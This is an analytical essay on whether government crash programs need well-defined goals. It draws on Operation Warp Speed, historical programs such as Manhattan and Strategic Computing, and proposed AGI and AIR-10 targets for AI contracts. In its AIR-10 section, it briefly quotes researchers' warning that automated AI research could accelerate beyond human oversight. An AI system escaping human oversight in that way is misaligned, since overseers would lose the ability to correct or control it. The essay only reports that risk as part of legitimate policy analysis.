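The HHS scale also shows why it is hard to separate the effect of clear criteria from that of mature science. Developers write the first draft of a target product profile at level 5, after they have shown that a candidate works in animals. People can usually specify a product in detail only once they understand it fairly well. Programs with clear targets will therefore tend to have mature science too, and someone comparing past programs could easily attribute speed to the targets when it came from the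 science.

### Money, authority and the epidemic

Companies saved a lot of time by overlapping steps. One told GAO that it normally spends six months reviewing phase 2 data before moving to phase 3, but this time spent three weeks. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. The FDA allowed this and moved staff to review data as they came in. In one case the agency turned a letter into formal guidance in two weeks, which usually takes a year. Clear criteria may have helped, since a reviewer can work faster when both sides know what the data have to show, but the FDA also had to be willing to change its routine.

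The program's leaders also had unusual authority. Slaoui and General Perna could make most decisions without asking permission. The program set up a team for each product, and every agency except the FDA had to inform that team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. Officials also avoided much of the usual procurement process by using flexible agreements, which accounted for about $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion. This authority would have sped up a program with a vague goal too, although it might have led that program in the wrong direction.

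Companies normally wait for approval before investing in large-scale production, but the government also paid them to start during the trials. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having the program's manufacturing capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States. The three months are an assumption, so the estimate measures the value of having that capacity sooner, not how much time the program saved.

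Once two vaccines had passed the test, manufacturing limited the program's speed. Staff at one plant said they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. According to GAO, companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February 2021 and 24 million a week from late February to late March. The criteria did not change during those months, but companies were adding production lines, and the government was giving their suppliers priority and helping to expand plants.

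The epidemic itself also made the trials faster. A vaccine trial ends when enough people have fallen ill. The FDA's criteria affected how many cases a company needed, but the time it took to reach that number depended on how common the disease was. For example, a trial with 15,000 people on placebo that needs 150 cases among them would take two months if 0.5% of them fell ill each month, and 20 months if the disease were a tenth as common.

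Finally, the program was lucky. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate the choice of vaccines with a model in which even the best possible set of six has a 74.5% chance of including at least one that works. By that estimate, the government had about a one-in-four chance of having nothing to distribute. If every vaccine had failed, the criteria would have been just as clear, but people would probably now cite the program as a warning about spending billions on unproven technology.

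### Treatments and diagnostic tests

Operation Warp Speed also covered COVID-19 treatments and diagnostic tests, which allows a comparison within the same emergency, with many of the same agencies and methods. D'Souza and colleagues describe the record in these areas as mixed and think a precise assessment needs more research. In a book on the pandemic, a group of experts judged it more harshly, calling it a "sputtering record of success".

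The criteria could explain the difference. A vaccine mainly had to stop healthy people from getting ill. A treatment might be for people in hospital or at home, and might aim to prevent death, shorten the illness or stop an infection from taking hold. A drug can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so success is harder to define in advance for a treatment.

But researchers testing treatments also had common standards. An NIH partnership called ACTIV used nine master protocols between April 2020 and May 2021. Under a master protocol, researchers test several drugs by the same rules and compare them with a shared control group. In this respect the treatment trials were more uniform than the vaccine trials, in which each company recruited its own placebo group.

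The case of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, is better evidence for the value of strict criteria. The FDA authorized it for some hospital patients in March 2020 under the ordinary legal standard, then revoked the authorization in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. That looser standard allowed a very quick authorization but produced no useful treatment, while the first vaccines to pass the FDA's stricter standard did work.

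The United States was slower than South Korea to roll out diagnostic tests, even though it is fairly easy to judge a test by trying it on samples known to contain the virus and samples known not to. An NIH program, RADx, later contributed to the authorization of 32 products and the supply of more than 840 million tests. People knew throughout how to measure accuracy, so a lack of criteria is unlikely to explain the slow start.

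The vaccine and treatment efforts also differed greatly in funding and management. By October 2020, the program had spent almost $10 billion on six vaccines and less than $1 billion on three antibody treatments, according to Wikipedia's article on the program. D'Souza and colleagues add that the teams for treatments and tests had less clearly defined portfolios and looser management. The treatments team first reviewed what the Defense Department, NIH and another HHS agency were already funding, and built its strategy on that, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022).

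Some of the treatments also met their criteria and then stopped working. The team gave priority to monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of proteins the immune system uses against a virus. It funded large-scale manufacturing before the trials finished, much as the program did for vaccines. The virus soon changed in ways that made the antibodies less effective. Clearer criteria would have helped only if they had required treatments to work against future variants, a requirement the program did not set for its vaccines either.

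Vaccines had more money, closer coordination and a simpler definition of success than treatments did, so comparing the two cannot show which of these made the difference. This would be true even if the treatments had failed outright, because all three factors would still have varied together.

### Could the program have been as fast without them?

The six vaccines offer another comparison, since the FDA applied the same thresholds to all of them. It authorized three by the end of February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi/GSK's. Sanofi/GSK fell behind because of disappointing results in its early trials, which also delayed large-scale manufacturing. The shared criteria cannot explain why some companies were more than a year faster than others, but they could still have made all six faster than they would otherwise have been.

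Measuring that effect would require a similar program with the same science, money and epidemic but no agreed test, and none exists. It is also unclear what would have happened without the new guidance. If the FDA had published nothing in June, companies would probably have settled their endpoints with the agency one by one, as they normally do, and would still have run placebo trials. In that case, the guidance may have only reduced negotiation and the risk of mistakes, while the older practice of testing vaccines this way mattered far more.

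The criteria plausibly helped. They let companies plan their trials with some confidence and gave the government a good basis for deciding where to place repeat orders. But nobody has isolated their share of the program's speed, and several other causes have more direct evidence. The FDA's test may have been essential for knowing which vaccines to distribute while having only a small effect on how soon they arrived.

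## Have other crash programs needed a well-defined goal?

Operation Warp Speed alone cannot show whether a crash program needs a clear goal, because it had so many other advantages. Several other programs had a clear goal and failed, and at least one had a very broad aim and succeeded.

### Five conditions for a crash program

D’Souza and colleagues argue that a problem suits a crash program if it meets five conditions:

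- The problem has national importance. Economists forecast that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A modest problem would not justify the expense.
- It is urgent. Either the losses grow every week, or a solution will be worth much less after a certain date. If a problem can wait, the government can save money by funding the most promising approach first and the others only if that one fails.
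- Solving it takes uncommon coordination between government agencies and companies.
- There is a well-defined technological goal.
- The commercial market is inadequate. By one estimate, early manufacturing capacity was worth $5,800 to the world for each course of vaccine. The United States paid at most $40 a course, so companies had too little reason to hurry.

They claim that the more concretely someone can specify what a program should produce, the more likely it is to succeed. A detailed target product profile keeps the work focused and helps outsiders judge whether the result would be worth having.

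Such a profile depends on settled science. For example, nobody can specify the dose of a vaccine before knowing which part of the microbe provokes immunity. D'Souza and colleagues add that crash programs can apply new science but rarely generate it, since discoveries can't be scheduled. They therefore recommend crash programs for technologies in the middle of the readiness scale, which are mature enough to specify but too far from the market for companies to finish alone.

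### Seven programs

The table compares seven programs. The column on science is a judgment made with hindsight.

| Program | Goal | Test of success | Science at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | An atomic bomb | A nuclear explosion | Fission known, no chain reaction yet | Succeeded in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961–1972 | People on the Moon and back | A landing and a safe return | Physics settled, engineering hard | Succeeded in 1969 |
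| Influenza vaccine, from 1941 | A vaccine for the US Army | Fewer cases among vaccinated soldiers | Virus isolated and grown in eggs | Succeeded in about two years |
| Anthrax vaccine, 1940s | A vaccine against a possible weapon | Protection from infection | Textbooks unreliable | Failed |
| War on Cancer, from 1971 | The conquest of cancer | None agreed | Disease poorly understood | Disputed |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984–1993 | Space-based missile defense | No full test short of an attack | Many components unproven | Never deployed |
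| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence, shown in three military systems | Numerical targets and demonstrations | Less mature than it seemed | One system in use, two canceled |

The Manhattan Project succeeded even though much of the science was unfinished when it began. Nobody had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction until physicists in Chicago did so in December 1942. The goal was still clear, because a nuclear explosion would be unmistakable. The project dealt with the uncertainty by spending heavily, about $37 billion in 2023 dollars. It built large plants for three methods of enriching uranium before it had finished testing any of them. However, physicists could already estimate from theory roughly what a bomb would need, so they had much more knowledge to build on than cancer researchers did in 1971.

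### Influenza and anthrax

The two wartime vaccine programs are the closest comparison because both were part of the same war effort and had an obvious goal. *Vaccine Innovation* (Hoyt, 2006) explains why one worked and the other did not. Kendall Hoyt later co-wrote the paper that proposed the five conditions, so this history is one of their sources and can't serve as an independent check on them.

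The Army set up a commission on influenza in 1941. Researchers had isolated the virus in 1933 and had since learned to grow it in chick embryos and measure antibodies against it. The remaining work was mostly to make a vaccine on a large scale and test whether it worked. In the fall of 1943, the commission began a study of more than 12,500 men, a few weeks before an influenza epidemic reached them. By early January, it had convincing evidence that the vaccine protected against influenza.

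Another Army trial, of a vaccine against pneumococcal pneumonia, had a similar design to the COVID-19 trials. Half of about 17,000 men got the vaccine and the other half got a placebo. Four of the vaccinated men and 26 of the others caught the disease, an efficacy of about 85%. The vaccine would have met the FDA's 2020 efficacy rule.

The anthrax vaccine was a project of the War Research Service, a civilian biological weapons agency that copied the administrative structure of the main wartime research office. Louis Julianelle, who led the anthrax work, had gathered from textbooks that the subject was "pretty well closed". He then found that commercial antisera did not work and sulfa drugs were useless, and he tried three kinds of vaccine without success.

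Secrecy also held back the anthrax researchers, who could not share information as freely as influenza researchers could. Anthrax was also too rare in people for a trial like the Army's. But the same agency produced a vaccine against botulinum toxin, so secrecy alone did not make success impossible. Hoyt gives the most likely explanation, which is that influenza researchers were applying existing knowledge while Julianelle had to make new discoveries.

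### Cancer and missile defense

In his 1971 State of the Union speech, President Nixon called for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. The law he signed that December greatly increased research funding. The aim was to eradicate cancer, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* quotes Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer institute, comparing this to trying to "land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

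Critics were calling the law a failure within a decade, and cancer was still the second leading cause of death in the United States nearly 45 years later. But Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) quotes Fred Appelbaum, the cancer center's deputy director, as calling the law's ultimate impact "extraordinary". He has an interest in praising the law, since he says the center would not exist without it. Both sides could be right, because the law failed to eradicate cancer but paid for a great deal of useful research. The case is weak evidence about goals, because the program lacked both an agreed test and a good understanding of the disease, and either could explain its slow progress.

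The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, cost about $63 billion in 2023 dollars. D'Souza and colleagues class it as a mission with a clearly defined objective. Engineers could test individual sensors and interceptors, but testing the whole system would have required a large missile attack. The United States never deployed the space-based defense. Supporters have argued that the program put useful pressure on the Soviet Union, but that was not the plan's goal.

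### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing was an earlier American crash program for AI. Between 1983 and 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, spent an extra $1 billion trying to create machine intelligence. A disagreement about the program's goals began before the program itself, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding.

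Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software and then see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific products with deadlines. Roland and Shiman compare this disagreement to a choice President Kennedy faced in 1961. His science adviser suggested desalinating sea water, which could have improved health around the world, but Kennedy chose the Moon because it had more political appeal.

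Cooper won, and the plan of October 1983 called for a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to advise Air Force pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. It set exact targets. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 km/h. The planners thought this would take an expert system, a program that follows rules written by specialists. It would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, while expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* gives the speech recognition targets as 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place.

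DARPA wrote a detailed profile while the science was unsettled, but based it on guesses about how the technology would work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later built a vehicle that reached 62 miles per hour on the highway. It used neural networks, which learn from examples, an approach Strategic Computing had discounted.

Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the Army's vehicle, did well in its demonstrations. In May 1985, the vehicle drove itself about a kilometer along a road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. In November 1987, it averaged 14 km/h, above the required 10, and steered around plastic trash cans.

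But the company and its partners increasingly built for the demonstrations. One road-following program assumed that the ground was flat. A program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its developers couldn't try it in a parking lot. In the two months before one demonstration, engineers ran more than 400 tests, which left little time for the university researchers who were supposed to try their own software on the vehicle.

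The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told them the work was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta was looking for existing techniques to put on a show. DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the project the following April. The Army had never shown much interest in it.

These demonstrations were much weaker acceptance tests than vaccine trials. The engineers could practice on the same road and adjust the software until the vehicle could drive it. A vaccine company also knew its test in advance, but it could not tailor a vaccine to the particular 30,000 people in its trial.

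The vehicle never came close to the target in the plan, but in the summer of 1987 it became the first to drive itself across open country on a route it had chosen. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) calls this the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving.

The other two products had mixed results. In a 1988 demonstration, the pilot's associate needed 180 minutes to process a simulated 30-minute flight. This was on schedule, since the planners expected faster computers, but the project ended without a system that pilots could use. The Navy adopted two expert systems from the battle management project. Instead of fixing the specifications first, it started with a rough prototype and improved it with the people who would use it. So the builders of the most successful of the three products relied least on a fixed specification. The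 Navy's commitment probably helped too, though the Air Force was also keen on the pilot's associate.

The underlying research programs also had numerical targets. According to Roland and Shiman, speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, while computer vision never produced a method that worked reliably outdoors. They conclude that Strategic Computing "went where the technology allowed it to go". They contrast it with Apollo, whose managers already had the components they needed or could get them. Strategic Computing's managers had to combine parts that nobody had yet invented.

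The goals were only part of the problem. The program had at least eight management schemes in ten years, its leaders kept leaving, and it suffered large budget cuts. In the late 1980s, DARPA shifted the effort toward very fast parallel computers for scientific work, where it did much better. GAO noticed the change in 1993, but Congress never asked what had happened to machine intelligence. A stated goal does little to hold a program accountable unless someone outside the program checks whether it has met the goal.

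### Programs with a loose aim

These cases show that a clear goal is not sufficient. A program that succeeded without one would show that it is also unnecessary, and DARPA's early funding of computing is an obvious candidate. J. C. R. Licklider set up the agency's computing office in 1962 because he wanted computers to extend what people could do. The historians Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, quoted by the Good Science Project, say that its early directors looked for "a contribution to the country which included a contribution to the military". The office supported time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer, as well as computer graphics and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Even the ARPANET's purpose was open at first. It could have become mainly a way to share distant computers, but its early users settled on e-mail.

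However, this was not a crash program, because it had no deadline and spread its spending over many years. People also remember its successes better than its failures, and Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of what it attempts. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of their book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. Loosely directed work can produce important technology, but these examples do not show that a government can get it sooner by spending more.

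The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most American military research in the Second World War, is a better candidate for a crash program without a well-defined goal. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) describes an agency that worked much like a crash program. It signed more than 2,000 contracts, worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, put speed ahead of cost, and funded rival efforts when it was unsure which would work. Yet the committee it grew out of had a mandate to study the "mechanisms and devices of warfare", which covers almost anything an army might want, so only winning the war could have shown that the work was done.

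OSRD's successes included radar and the mass production of penicillin. In the summer of 1941, the United States did not have enough penicillin to treat a single patient, but by D-Day in June 1944 it had enough for its own forces and its allies. Most of the science was already done, since Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin's effect in 1928 and a team at Oxford had purified it by 1939. OSRD's medical committee helped companies learn to produce penicillin from mold and paid for attempts to synthesize it in case that failed.

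Each of these projects had a much clearer goal than the agency did. According to Hoyt, OSRD's director, Vannevar Bush, wanted scientists to have freedom in their work but to agree on their objectives beforehand. OSRD is therefore good evidence that a crash program can manage without a single overall goal, but not that its individual projects could have managed without theirs.

### The list of missions

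D'Souza and colleagues also compiled a list of past American missions, with seven innovation missions, including the Manhattan Project, Apollo, GPS and the Human Genome Project, and four infrastructure missions, such as the Panama Canal. Because of how they compiled it, the list can't be used to conclude that successful programs have clear goals.

They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's AI chatbot, for important US government projects that had a deadline and a tangible goal of producing or inventing something. They then removed those that were obviously not missions or that cost less than $1 billion in 2023 dollars.

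Testing whether clear goals matter requires comparing the success rates of programs with and without them. This search could find only programs with clear goals. The list omits OSRD and DARPA's early funding of computing. Even if every program on the list had succeeded, programs with loose aims could have succeeded just as often.

The search may also have missed failures, because people write more about successful projects and are more likely to call them important. Strategic Computing is not on the list either, though it had tangible goals, a ten-year plan and a cost of $1 billion even before adjusting for inflation. The list does include the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the search did not miss every failure.

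D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the programs subjectively, and they do not present the list as a test of their conditions. They base their case for clear goals mainly on the argument about product profiles and on the wartime vaccines.

### Do clear goals cause success?

Clear goals and mature science tend to occur together, so even with a complete list of crash programs, success that seems to come from clear goals may be due to the science.

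The influence of science is plausible given how people choose goals. In the wartime vaccine programs, outside experts often checked that a vaccine was feasible before the military would sponsor it. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of wartime research, made a similar point in a 1945 letter to the New York Times. He recommended keeping scientists on a chosen target in applied work, which suited wartime because "the targets can be chosen with a reasonable degree of certainty". In pure science, he thought the only proven method was to back brilliant people and let them direct themselves.

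The cases mostly fit this explanation. Influenza and anthrax researchers had equally clear goals, as did speech and vision researchers, and those with more mature science did better. Self-driving vehicles also fit. In 2004, DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cover about 140 miles of desert, and none finished. In 2005, five vehicles completed a course of about 130 miles. The aim had changed little since the 1980s, but computers, sensors and software had improved greatly.

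None of the cases offers the opposite comparison, in which two programs had equally mature science but only one had a clear goal. The Manhattan Project is probably the best argument that goals matter in their own right. In 1944, its scientists had to replace their design for a plutonium bomb. Because they all knew what they were trying to build, they could change the method without reconsidering the goal. But they also had an enormous budget and a war to win.

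Maturity also has a weakness as an explanation, because people often judge it after they know the outcome. Julianelle's textbooks treated anthrax as a solved problem, and the technologies behind Strategic Computing seemed ripe in the early 1980s. If either program had worked, historians might now describe its science as mature. An official deciding whether to start a program does not have that hindsight, and a precise target is poor evidence of maturity, since both programs had one.

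A clear goal has a more certain benefit after the money is spent, when it helps people judge whether the program worked. Nobody disputes that DARPA's vehicle fell short of its goal of crossing 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 km/h, but people still disagree about whether the National Cancer Act worked, half a century after it passed. In a slide presentation of their paper, D'Souza and colleagues say that a defined goal serves to "concentrate attention" and "evaluate success". These programs provide much better evidence that a goal helps people evaluate success than that it concentrates attention.

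## Does frontier AI have an agreed target?

The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945 at the Trinity site in New Mexico, and everyone on the project then knew that they had succeeded. By contrast, Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that people don't even agree on how they would recognize artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Similarly, researchers who study animals still argue about what counts as general intelligence in an animal and how to test for it.

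The article is undated, but it mentions an American AI Initiative signed in February of the same year, which places it in 2019. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's, which they put at about $30 billion in modern money. That no longer holds, since Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

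They also separated AGI from narrow AI, which is built for one task such as chess or facial recognition. They thought success in narrow AI was "typically unambiguous", since the aim is often to beat the best human. But the distinction has weakened because one general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and find flaws in cryptography.

People have also proposed more exact definitions of AGI, but these measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and not under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. An economic definition could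 not settle the matter without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so someone else might sort them differently. But more evidence about what AI can do would not resolve a disagreement about what to measure.

To be usable in a government contract that pays for results, any of these definitions would have to meet three conditions. A court or auditor would have to be able to tell whether a system had passed, the test would have to stay the same between signing and payment, and the buyer should still want the system once it has passed. The FDA's criteria for vaccines met all three reasonably well, even though they left out transmission and lasting protection.

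### The US-China Commission's definition

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress, in its first recommendation, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and said they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, quotes the recommendation in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*.

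These two phrases set different standards. An AI might match "human capabilities" by doing as well as an ordinary adult, but the second phrase requires it to beat the best specialist at everything. A contract would have to specify which standard applied.

No finite set of tests could show that a system beats the best people at *every* task, though a single loss would show that it doesn't. A buyer could settle for a random sample of tasks. By the rule of three, if the system won on all of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the buyer could be 95% confident that it would lose on fewer than about 1 task in 100. But random sampling requires a list of all cognitive tasks, and nobody has one. Whoever wrote the list would have a lot of influence over the result.

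The human baseline is also changing. Leading mathematicians now work with AI, so the contract would have to specify whether the system must beat a mathematician working alone or one using a rival company's model.

A system that met the Commission's definition would be extremely valuable, but so would many systems that did not. One that surpassed every scientist and engineer but not the best novelists would fail, and a company paid only for success would get nothing for building it. However, the Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, and officials using that authority could have written narrower tests into the contracts.

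Ball's main complaint is that the Commission gave no argument for its proposal. As far as he could tell, the term AGI appeared nowhere else in a report of nearly 800 pages. Yet the proposal would have given the government first claim on Nvidia's chips, data centers, and anything else it thought AGI required. Ball thought this came close to command-and-control powers over those resources and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, though it would not have allowed the government to seize private property.

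He also doubts that AGI resembles a bomb. He compares it to electricity or computers, which armies depend on but nobody would think to develop through a Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina make a similar comparison with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal while people disagreed about what form it should take. If AI is like this, the project may never be finished.

Many of Ball's other objections concern how the program would work. He asks whether large general models would provide a decisive military advantage, since the military uses in the Commission's report, such as autonomous drones, probably don't depend on them. He also asks whether the United States would win a race run by governments, when China might be able to build power stations and gather chips in one place faster, and whether AGI needs data centers costing $100 billion. Evidence since then on the need for such spending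 is mixed. Companies have spent far more than that, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains.

The objection most relevant to the target is about who would choose between the companies' technical approaches. Operation Warp Speed could fund six vaccines and use trials to choose among them. An AGI program could also fund several companies, but under the Commission's definition it would have no equivalent trial, so officials would have to rely on judgment and might choose badly.

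### The AGI clauses between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, signed a contract whose terms would change once OpenAI had built AGI. At first, OpenAI's board had the sole power to declare that it had done so, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. This was a weak acceptance test because one party to the contract decided whether the condition had been met.

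The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Auditors can check profits, so this test is far easier to verify than most definitions of AGI. But it has little to do with intelligence, since a company could earn that much from a modest product with a billion users or lose money on a brilliant system.

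In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* explains. This is a sensible fix because a panel can reach a verdict even when the definition is vague, and contracts often send disputes to an arbitrator for the same reason. But a panel can't as easily let a company know in advance what it has to achieve, which was the main benefit of the FDA's June 2020 guidance.

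The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026, the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. On April 27, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry closely, thinks this ended the AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement was meant to simplify the partnership and make it more predictable.

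This is probably the best evidence about how AGI works as a contract term, because both companies had good lawyers and a lot of money at stake. They changed who could declare AGI, then apparently stopped tying payments to that declaration. But they were renegotiating many other terms at the same time, so the vagueness of AGI may have been only one of their reasons.

### The scored definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. Its 33 authors include people who disagree about much else in AI, such as Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and assigns 10 points to each, so a system must score all 100 points to count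 as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This is much closer to an acceptance test than the Commission's definition, but a contract would still need to add to it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. They expect people to grade systems themselves, and accept that different graders may reach different scores. They had good reason to avoid a fixed set, because a company can train its model on one, while a grader with a task description can write new questions. But the more freedom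 the grader has, the less certain a company can be about how its model will be tested.

The total also depends on how the scores for each ability are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally and say that other weightings could be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of averaging rules, some of which penalize a system more heavily for its weakest abilities. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%. Averaging their square roots and squaring the result gives 49%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

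If a government promised $1 billion to the first company whose system reached 90%, a system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory could win, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a form of "amnesia". The government could fix this by also requiring a minimum score for every ability. The FDA did something similar when it set minimums for both the estimate of efficacy and the lower bound of its confidence interval.

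It is harder to say whether the buyer would get what it wanted. The definition deliberately leaves out specialized, economically valuable skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts automation. It also gives no credit for exceeding an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a later model can't score higher there even if it proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. A government interested in science might value that proof more than another 20 points in other areas.

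### AIR-10 and Laye's proposal

"AIR-10" is a target defined as an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. Building bigger data centers or better chips does not count. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) coined the term in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* for a forecasting workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

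They propose testing for it with an experiment. An organizer would randomly assign research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which teams had used the system would then rate the quality of the results. The system would pass if one week with it produced work as good as ten weeks without it. Like a vaccine trial, the experiment has random assignment, a comparison group and blinded assessment, and it works regardless of how the system was built.

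The experiment would be expensive, because research quality varies a lot from team to team. Suppose the buyer wants 95% confidence that judges would rate a week's work with the AI no more than half a standard deviation below ten weeks' work without it, and an 80% chance of passing a system that is ten times faster. The usual formula gives about 63 teams in each group. If each team has five people, the comparison group would spend about 60 person-years working without modern AI. The organizer could reduce this by having every team work both ways on different problems, but there are few leading research teams, and their employers want them to do other things.

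Anderson-Samways and Delaney concede that nobody may ever run the test. In that case, they would leave the decision to a panel of experts, who could compare how quickly teams progressed before and after they got the system. This is roughly the procedure OpenAI and Microsoft adopted for AGI in 2025, except that the panel would have a much clearer question to answer.

Comparing AIR-10 with researchers working without recent AI keeps the target fixed as AI improves. But fewer and fewer researchers work that way. A team that has relied on AI for years may be unusually slow without it, which would make the new system look better than it is.

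Informal measures could give very different answers about whether a target had been met. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If code were the measure, the company would easily have passed a tenfold target. But Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that its AI led 26% of its research and development work in August. If the AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, the AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. This calculation ignores any extra research that AI makes possible, so the true speedup could be higher.

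Sebastien Laye's article in the Washington Examiner makes the strongest case that a government could use such a target. He rejects a second Manhattan Project. He argues that the government planned and scheduled the first one in detail, whereas the leading AI researchers now work in a few private companies, and he doubts that the administration wants to manage them. He proposes that the government do what those companies can't easily do themselves. It would define AIR-10 and set its benchmarks and tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, and coordinate computing power and infrastructure. It would also protect the companies from foreign spies, form partnerships with allied countries, and manage what the public learns about the results.

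Laye gives two main reasons for urgency. He writes that China's government is directly involved in AI research, while American companies face it with little coordination. Those companies are also inexperienced at counterespionage, so a Chinese agency might steal what they develop. He sees AIR-10 as a step toward AGI because he expects automated researchers to solve the remaining problems soon after.

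The vaccine criteria support Laye's case. The FDA did not derive its 50% threshold from a calculation, but companies could plan around it because the agency had the authority to set and apply it. An AI target would not have to settle what intelligence is either. It might be enough for the government to pick a reasonable test, publish it early and refuse to change it. The United States already has agencies that could do some of this work, and Laye mentions the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

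AIR-10 would also leave companies free to choose their methods, as the vaccine criteria did. But the government would be choosing a use for AI, which it did not do with vaccines. Almost everyone wanted fewer people to die of COVID-19, but it is much less clear that everyone wants AI research to go ten times faster. Anderson-Samways and Delaney quote other researchers' warning that such a feedback loop might accelerate beyond human oversight, and some people would treat reaching AIR-10 as a reason to stop. The FDA could also draw on decades of placebo trials when it wrote its criteria, but nobody has run the AIR-10 experiment, so the government would have to develop the test while companies were already working toward it.

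Laye gave no calculation or evidence for his forecast that all this would take only a year. At the workshop, six professional forecasters and five policy experts instead estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build and acquire AIR-10. Assuming that someone in the United States built it first by 2035, they put the chance at 34% on average, with a range of 11–61%. One reason for their doubt was that nothing about the threshold would grab attention, which could keep the government from acting in time. The Trinity test was unmistakable, but a company might cross the AIR-10 threshold without being sure it had.

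### Renaming AI

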